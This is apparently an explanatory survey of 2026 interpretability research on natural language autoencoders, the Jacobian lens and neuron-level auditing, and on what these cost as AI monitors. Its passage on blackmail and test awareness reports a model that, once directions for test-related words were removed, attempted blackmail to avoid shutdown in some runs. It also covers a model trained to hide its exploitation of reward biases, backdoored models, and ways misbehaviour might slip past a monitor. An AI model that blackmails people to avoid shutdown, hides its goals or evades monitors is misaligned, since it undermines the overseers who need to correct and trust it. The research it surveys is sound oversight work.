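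Both results are possible because an explanation only has to identify an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. If a verbalizer wrote "a recipe for bread" whenever the text was about banking, the reconstructor could learn the association and reconstruct the activation with low error. Translating the explanation into French would preserve the mistake, so the tests for a hidden code would not detect it.

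Zhang and Turner tested a version of this scenario on a 7B Qwen model. They had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normal one, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible. For the normal NLA, 7.6 percent of claims were plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning, so the training had made it less truthful.

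This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work showing that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes that token, accounts for most of the reconstruction. When they trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. So at least for this model, a high FVE mainly shows that the verbalizer can identify the current token. The paragraphs about the wider context, where an investigator would look for motives, hardly affect the score.

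But reinforcement learning removes some errors. When Zhang and Turner had Claude express a love of the ancient city of Carthage in every description, only 0.6 percent of explanations still mentioned it after 200 training steps. Praise for Carthage takes up space without distinguishing one activation from another, whereas false details that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so they remain.

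Lek and colleagues tried changing the reward. Suppose an activation is an arrow that could point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur. Knowing that the arrow is horizontal then helps, so the verbalizer is rewarded for saying so.

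| Model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. Flow-NLA lowered this share for every model while the explanations stayed about as useful, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

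### Deciding which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for their themes and put little weight on names, quotations and other details. They trust a claim more when it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens, because they found that such claims were more often true. They compare claims about the input with the actual text, and they try to confirm claims about the model's reasoning by other means, such as attribution graphs, changes to the prompt or a search of the training data. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets is too noisy to determine whether the claim is true.

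The researchers based these rules on claims they could check against a text. The rules may work less well for claims about motives or plans, where a false claim that recurs would look just like a true one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict what a model does. In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behavior. Claude could read the conversation and, in some runs, query an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

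Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the three tools improved the predictions. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. Planted secrets are easier to find because they appear in the explanation as a topic that is not in the prompt. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something already in the prompt, so an explanation that repeats it adds little.

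The test included only behaviors whose causes researchers could establish by editing the prompt. NLAs might be more useful where no such experiment is possible, but researchers would also find it harder to notice wrong explanations in those cases.

### The cost of one reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the length of an explanation at about 500 tokens. The verbalizer is the same size as the model it reads, and it needs one forward pass (a run through all its layers) for each token it writes. One reading therefore takes about 500 forward passes, while the model needed only one to process the token. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the ratio is

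$$\frac{500 \times 2P}{2P} = 500$$

This ratio doesn't depend on $P$, so readings don't take relatively more compute as models grow, but they take a lot at every size. By comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features uses about a fifteenth of the compute of a forward pass to find the active features at one token of Llama 3.1 8B.

Torrielli and colleagues report that the verbalizers released for open models write shorter explanations, averaging 130 tokens. The table shows what explaining activations at one layer would cost at $1 per million tokens, excluding the cost of the verbalizer's prompt and of having anyone read the results.

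| Tokens explained | 130-token explanations | 500-token explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All of a 1,000-token answer | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| All of a million-token agent run | $130 | $500 |
| 5 percent of a million-token run | $6.50 | $25 |
| 50 tokens from one transcript | $0.0065 | $0.025 |

At the same price, running the agent for a million tokens would cost $1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, which already produces five million tokens of explanation at 500 tokens per explanation. They also consider it infeasible to read every token during reinforcement learning. The public service on Neuronpedia, described in Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), allows each user 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. Reading a million-token run would take about 22 days at that limit.

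Training is a smaller obstacle. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. Anthropic estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for the much smaller Gemma 2 9B would take more than six times as many GPU-hours, though the transcoder covers every layer and the NLA covers only one.

Reading only a sample of tokens takes less compute, and choosing the sample well makes it more informative. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations for transcripts with either an attack hidden in the prompt or a model concealing something. They counted an audit as successful if at least one explanation mentioned the threat. A simple program then chose 5 percent of the positions using only the chat's structure, such as who wrote each part and where messages began and ended.

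On three of the four datasets, reading only the positions the program chose kept 96 to 100 percent of the success rate from reading every position. Reading a random 5 percent kept between 59 and 100 percent. On the fourth dataset, which contained lies spread over whole conversations, the program's choice kept 81 percent. The transcripts had median lengths of only 74 to 264 tokens, and the program had learned from examples in which the researchers already knew which threat to look for. An explanation that mentioned the threat counted as a success even if it got the details wrong.

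Reading even 5 percent of a transcript's tokens takes too much compute for routine monitoring. The verbalizer would write 6.5 tokens for every token in the transcript with 130-token explanations, and 25 with 500-token explanations. A developer who used as much compute on readings as on running the model could read only one token in 500 at the longer length. A random sample that sparse would usually miss a short episode of misbehavior. An NLA would be much more practical if a monitor that needs less compute found suspicious passages first, but that monitor would also have to catch the cases that matter.

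## Reading only what a model could put into words

Another way to save effort is to read only the part of an activation that matters most for oversight. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a part exists. Its experiments on Anthropic's Claude models suggest that a small set of representations carries what a model can report and silently reason with, while much more processing runs automatically. The researchers found this set with the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words and needs far less compute than a natural language autoencoder.

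### From an activation to a list of words

The lens ranks words by how much an activation tends to make the model say them, either now or later in the text. To build it, researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at one layer would change each number at the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over tokens and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

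$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{passages},\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h^{L}_{s}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $L$ is the final layer, and $s$ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result, and apply $W_U$, the model's own table for turning its final list of numbers into vocabulary scores:

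$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{\ell}_{t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{\ell}_{t})\bigr)$$

The averaging separates what the model could say from how it happens to be using a concept in one context. Suppose researchers slightly strengthen the representation of a spider in three prompts, with these made-up effects on the scores of three words:

| Prompt | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
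| Question about legs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| List of zoo animals | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Story set in an attic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the question about legs, this representation has its largest effect on "8". On average, though, it affects "spider" most, so the lens associates it with that word.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. This assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true only near the end of the model. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by learning to predict the model's final output from each layer, but it tends to give the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars and then its color, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until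 58 percent of the way through the model, and the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent onward.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Even a lens built from ten passages beat both alternatives.

### How much the readable part contains

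The experiments are based on global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialized processes run in the brain in parallel, and people can report and reason about only the few things that reach a channel all these processes share. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a set of representations in a language model with the same functions as this channel, and they call their candidate the J-space.

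To measure its size, the researchers approximated activations as sums of lens directions, one for each vocabulary token, and kept adding directions until another lens direction helped no more than a random one. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at a median of about 25 directions. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The token lists were mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mainly showed the next token.

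Twenty-five words can represent far fewer ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared at once across the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list contained only animals, the lens soon showed nearly all 80 of them, including ones the model had not yet reached, so the model was apparently representing the category through its members. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the contents may be best understood as a single context.

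### Swapping a silent step

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this step, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the activation $h$. If $V$ contains the directions for the two words, the calculation is

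$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{new} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ measures the amounts of the two words, $c$ holds those amounts and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. The model then answered "6".

On 50 questions with a silent intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model used the concepts before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" swap had changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8", both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

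Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 questions, the researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part made of lens directions, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
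|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averages | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

This is the best evidence for reading selectively. The remainder held most of the variance, but it influenced these answers mainly by changing the J-space at later steps.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But swaps were less reliable across a wider range of facts. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions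 that the lens doesn't detect. In either case, a monitor that read only the lens would miss this activity.

### Removing the words

If silent reasoning depends on the J-space, removing its contents should damage reasoning more than it damages routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a range of layers, but kept the directions for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

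In tests on 14 tasks, the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems declined less when it wrote out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold those steps internally.

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space, so it is hard to tell in advance which tasks will fail. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself.

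The same information can also be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke lines at about the right column, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, counts appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke lines. So the model can track a quantity and act on it without the quantity appearing in the lens.

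### Results on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to test the lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic had shared a draft and invited Nanda's comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed.

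The team found intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and could change the model's answers by swapping those concepts. They also replicated a test involving typing errors. Swaps only weakly changed what the model said it was thinking of. For questions with two factual steps, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the result doesn't show that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

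The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which matters because silent planning and calculation are among the things a monitor would most need to catch. As Nanda points out, the failures could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to the model being less capable, so they don't refute the results on Claude. But for now the evidence that silent reasoning passes through the J-space is much stronger for Claude than for this open model. Anthropic has released code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models, so other researchers can test it more widely.

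### A reading for less than one percent of a forward pass

The lens needs very little compute. Llama 3.1 405B has a residual stream of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Counting one multiplication per weight, reading one layer at one token takes this share of a forward pass:

$$\frac{16{,}384^2 + 128{,}256 \times 16{,}384}{4.05 \times 10^{11}} \approx 0.6\%$$

Reading all the layers between 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth, where Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space most useful in Claude, would take about 40 percent of the compute of a forward pass. A monitor that looked for only 100 chosen words could store their directions in advance and check all those layers with about 0.03 percent of that compute. Both figures are estimates from the model's dimensions, not measurements.

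If running the model costs $1 per million tokens, applying the lens to one layer throughout a million-token agent run would cost about 0.6 cents, compared with $500 for a 500-token NLA explanation of every token. The lens's cost relative to running the model also falls as dense models grow. It is about 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.6 percent for the larger model, mainly because the larger model has 50 times the parameters but the same vocabulary.

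Building the lens takes one backward pass per passage for each number in the residual stream, and these passes cover all layers at once. With 1,000 passages, building a lens for the 405B model takes roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.005 percent of the model's training compute. Nanda's team built a lens for a 397B mixture-of-experts model from four passages in about an hour on eight H200 chips, though they didn't test it thoroughly.

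Reading the lists would cost more than producing them. Nanda suggests giving a language model the top ten words at every token. Even at one layer, a million-token run would produce ten million words, which would cost at least $10 to process at the same price. That is still much less than the NLA would cost, and the cost doesn't depend on how many neurons the model has. It is unclear whether the number of words that matter grows with model size, because Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how the J-space scales.

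### Whether the readable part is enough for oversight

The argument for monitoring only the J-space is that a harmful plan in an unfamiliar situation probably takes several steps of reasoning. If such reasoning has to pass through the J-space, a monitor that reads the J-space should find signs of the plan.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words related to testing, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and said the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent.

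Nanda cautions that the removal may only have stopped the model from writing those words, which would have affected its later choices. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the model had also never attempted blackmail in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

The lens also gave signs of a planted motive. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal this, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readout at the start of responses, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers knew which words to look for. Nanda was impressed but warned that this kind of training may make a model represent the narrow subject of its training all the time, which a naturally misaligned model might not do.

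Some harmful computations may still bypass the J-space, as the harmless computation in the line-length experiment does. If training rewards a form of misbehavior often enough, that misbehavior may become just as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and decline to call the lens sufficient for monitoring.

The inference also depends on a stronger claim than the experiments establish. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who also contributed to the external commentary, accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one unified stream, since different representations might become available through separate mechanisms. For example, some could serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence on each other. In that case, finding that several kinds of reasoning use the J-space would be weak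 evidence that an untested kind does too.

Dehaene and Naccache identify a related problem with relying on what a model can report. People often invent explanations for their own choices, and Anthropic researchers previously found that a model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with its actual method. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. The swap experiments show that the J-space's contents can affect an answer, but not that they include every important step.

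The lens may also miss or garble what is in the J-space, because it has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black". Qwen's vocabulary, by contrast, has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found them active on ambiguous sentences. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that the lens can't show.

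Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which finds directions for about 12,700 whole words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. It handled longer words much better, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, and researchers still had to choose the words in advance. The noisy early layers are harder to fix, because they may contain nothing the model could report, or they may contain reportable content in a form the lens can't read.

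Even a correct list of words leaves out how the words relate. "Leverage" and "murder" appeared in the blackmail test even though the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. The same words could come from a model that is planning a crime, rejecting one or recognizing that someone wants to tempt it. A monitor that flagged every such word would raise many false alarms.

Rare events make this worse. In audits of Opus 4.6, an NLA-based system flagged signs of unspoken test awareness at 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. A score based on two words in the lens ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. That is a useful signal, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other positions would raise about 940 false alarms for at most 198 real cases.

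The lens could still help decide where to use more expensive methods. If it selected 1 percent of the tokens in a million-token run, reading only those with an NLA would cost about $5, compared with $500 for the whole run. Gurnee and colleagues used 18 claims about six transcripts to test how much an auditing agent could learn from the lens alone. On four of the transcripts, this agent did about as well as one with an NLA, although the reference answers came from earlier NLA work and so favored the NLA.

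The lens did worse on the other two. In one, Opus 4.6 answered an English conversation in Russian. Unlike the NLA's explanations, the lens showed nothing specific to Russian before the word "vodka", so a filter based on it would have skipped the earlier tokens.

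## Whether neurons can be read without a learned dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all require researchers to train a second model before they can interpret the first. Many researchers accepted this extra step because they believed superposition had made neurons unreadable. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence for that belief. If Cammarata is right, researchers can label neurons directly, and the model's design determines how many units they must label.

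### The case against the classic examples

Superposition was discouraging because it implied that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. A network could combine unrelated concepts in many ways that worked about equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts would reveal almost nothing about the others.

Cammarata helped establish this view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives a simpler explanation for the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of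 cars: it responded to a V shape that both share.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which had been another reason for pessimism. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that a shortage of neurons had not caused the problem, since the retrained network had no more neurons than the original.

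The experiment is good evidence about InceptionV1, although "easy to interpret" is a subjective judgment. It is weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only sorts images into 1,000 categories and so probably needs far fewer concepts per neuron than a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, even though each step from one meaning to the next made sense.

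To check whether this also explains the old, messy network, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret during training. These neurons were expanding into neighboring concepts.

Almost any two things can be related through a long enough chain of associations. Even if each step in the chain was reasonable, someone given the label "the letters 'iy'" would not expect the neuron to activate on "do it yourself". Recursive generalization may therefore explain why a neuron has several meanings, but one meaning still would not be enough to describe it. Researchers could, however, use the meanings they know to look for related ones, which they could not do if the meanings were mixed arbitrarily.

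### More neurons, narrower concepts

Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Where a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one might have several neurons for specific cars.

If language models grow in the same way, labeling their neurons remains a finite job. Amodei guessed that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, and a feature dictionary would have to include them all. Labeling each neuron's positive and negative activations separately would take only 917,504 labels for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.4 million for the 405B model. The number of labels would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters in dense models.

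But narrower concepts make each label harder to get right. Suppose a small model has one neuron for cars and a large one has 50, for different makes and decades. The label "cars" would distinguish text that activates any of those 50 from random text, but would be nearly useless for telling the 50 neurons apart. Narrow concepts are also rarer. Finding 20 examples of a concept that comes up once in a million tokens takes about 20 million tokens of text. If the concept comes up once in ten million tokens, it takes about 200 million.

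Reading the neurons behind a single token doesn't take less work in larger models either. A study of 23 models by inneratom-ai found that larger dense models need more neurons per token, though these are a smaller share of the model's total.

### What "one main job" means

The essay's central estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open dense model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

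In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Models have changed since then, but researchers also have better tools, and splitting a neuron by sign removes one source of mixed meanings. Liu and colleagues, who also used recent methods, found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method splits descriptions into separate conditions, while Cammarata's estimate counts related offshoots as part of one job.

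The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The cutoff can be a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation or a percentile of its activations. Suppose the strongest activation is 10 and the neuron exceeds 5 on one token in 100,000. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only those tokens, which might all be about the Titanic. A cutoff at the top 1 percent keeps 1,000 times as many, and most of them could be about something else.

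Cammarata acknowledges this dependence and prefers to trust each neuron's natural range instead of applying a standard cutoff to all of them. That may be the best way to study one neuron, but it makes a percentage across millions of neurons hard to reproduce. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept the estimate partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

Some errors make neurons look harder to read than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool examined only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures.

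If 2 to 4 percent of the poles in Llama 3.1 405B could not be explained, that would still be about 270,000 to 540,000 poles. An auditor would want to know whether anything dangerous depended on them.

### Removing the weak activations

In Goodfire's technical follow-up, published on November 10, Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test three reasons neurons might be unworkable. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when they fire.

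The best-known figure comes from the first test, in which setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert activations to zero raised loss by 2.9 percent. This test measures how much the model's average predictions depend on weak activations, and it does not use any labels. As inneratom-ai pointed out, the figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token.

An average can also hide concentrated damage. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, so that a rise of 2.9 percent adds 0.058:

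| How the damage is spread | Rise in loss on affected tokens | Effect on the right token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all tokens | 0.058 | Falls by about 6% |
| Over one token in 10 | 0.58 | Falls by about 44% |
| Over one token in 100 | 5.8 | Falls to about 1/330 of its value |

In the last case the model would still write fluent text, but it might fail at the few steps that decide whether an answer is right. Tigges and colleagues have a section on "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that dropping the weakest activations harmed reasoning. Double-negative activations are presumably those where both sums that a neuron multiplies are negative. Their product is positive but usually small, because the curve flattens the first sum almost to zero, so a rule that ranks activations by size would tend to discard it.

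Bushnaq (2024) raised the general worry before Goodfire's paper, pointing out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq suggested that GPT-4 might lose 95 percent of its circuits and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. The rise in Goodfire's paper is far smaller than half a unit, so the damage is probably not on that scale. Still, the same percentage increase in loss could mean more lost ability in a stronger model.

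Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports labeling neurons from their strong activations, but it still leaves many neurons to read. Each neuron is in one of those ranges on 6 percent of tokens, so on an average token, 6 percent of all neurons are in one of them. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 27,500 neurons per token.

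Choi and colleagues noticed in Llama that weak activations can matter more for a particular answer than they do on average. Both findings can be true because a single strong activation may outweigh any single weak one, while many weak ones together may decide a close choice.

### Grouping a neuron's roles

In the second test, Tigges and colleagues look at how many roles a neuron has. They trace which earlier neurons drive its activation in a given text and how later neurons use its output, then cluster these small circuits into groups called modes. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

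Modes partly resolve the dispute about what counts as one thing. Researchers can check whether the neuron plays the same role in two texts, rather than whether a person would consider the texts related. How alike two texts look doesn't determine whether they belong to the same mode. Someone still has to choose how similar two circuits must be to share a cluster, though, so the number of modes depends partly on judgment.

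The team found that a majority of neurons have either a single mode or one whose causal effect is far larger than the others'. The rest usually have a small number of modes. This claim is more cautious than the essay's 90 percent, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Even if rare modes have little effect on average, they could be a problem for safety work, because misbehavior is also rare. For example, a neuron labeled "Colorado" would be easy to overlook in an investigation of something related to tornadoes.

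### Descriptions written by research agents

In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model then used each description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time.

Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of passages, whether or not they activate the neuron. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also pick 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2 percent of its choices would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. On the harder test in *Sparse Transformer*, labels for an ordinary dense model were right only 56.5 percent of the time. The labels and models differed, so the gap doesn't measure a flaw in Goodfire's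 descriptions, but it shows how much the choice of test can affect accuracy.

The simulation test, in which predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones, is harder. If $L_{off}$ is the loss with the neuron ablated, $L_{sim}$ the loss with simulated values, and $L_{best}$ the lowest loss that the procedure could achieve, the score is

$$\frac{L_{off} - L_{sim}}{L_{off} - L_{best}}$$

Goodfire's descriptions scored 73 percent. The score is the share of repairable damage that the simulation undoes, and the repairable damage may be less than the total. For example, if ablating a neuron raises loss by 0.010 and a perfect description could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73 percent means the simulation undoes about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total damage.

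The score also comes from ablating a single neuron. If researchers simulated every neuron in a model at once, the errors would probably build up from layer to layer, as they did when Anthropic replaced all the feed-forward layers of a research model with a transcoder.

In another test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to pass, and the text was new, so the result is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to. The test doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, because one that mentioned Colorado but not tornadoes could still pass.

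### One output from unrelated inputs

Two weeks after Goodfire's paper, Jasmine Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, published two posts on neurons. The first revisits three objections: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap look at what makes a neuron fire and also at what it adds to the residual stream.

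The "John" neuron is polysemantic if classified by its inputs, since a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel have almost nothing in common. But it promotes the word "John" in both cases, so it has a single function if classified by its output.

The neuron also shows why the sign matters. Its gate (the sum that passes through the curve) is open only when the other sum is negative, so its important activations are negative. It promotes "John" by subtracting its list of output weights.

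Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so this result doesn't imply that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap interpret output weights with the Jacobian lens, which ranks single tokens. If a neuron also carried information that the lens can't express as single tokens, such as a count of the characters in a line, it might look simpler than it is.

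To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If this holds generally, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without first translating between them, and one description of an output direction can apply to much of the model. This result seems to conflict with the failure of the logit lens, which reads middle layers as if they used the last layer's coordinates. Both findings could be right if the meaning of outputs changes mainly in the last few layers.

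The third objection still holds, but in a weaker form. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An investigator could therefore recognize how the model recalls a fact, though not by looking at a single neuron. Arora and colleagues at Transluce similarly traced the Dallas question through neurons labeled with Texas and capitals.

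### Detecting, steering and auditing

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and what the Jacobian lens showed about their outputs. Neither method required training a dictionary or collecting labeled examples.

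The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly found that sparse autoencoder features performed worse than a simple linear probe. A trained classifier is still the better choice when a developer has thousands of examples of the harm, so neurons are more useful before anyone has collected examples.

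Neurons did better at steering. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so researchers can add that list themselves to push the model toward a concept. Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as trained methods. The result also confirms that the descriptions they used to choose the neurons capture something about what the neurons do, not just what activates them.

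For audits, they compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems:

- a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger
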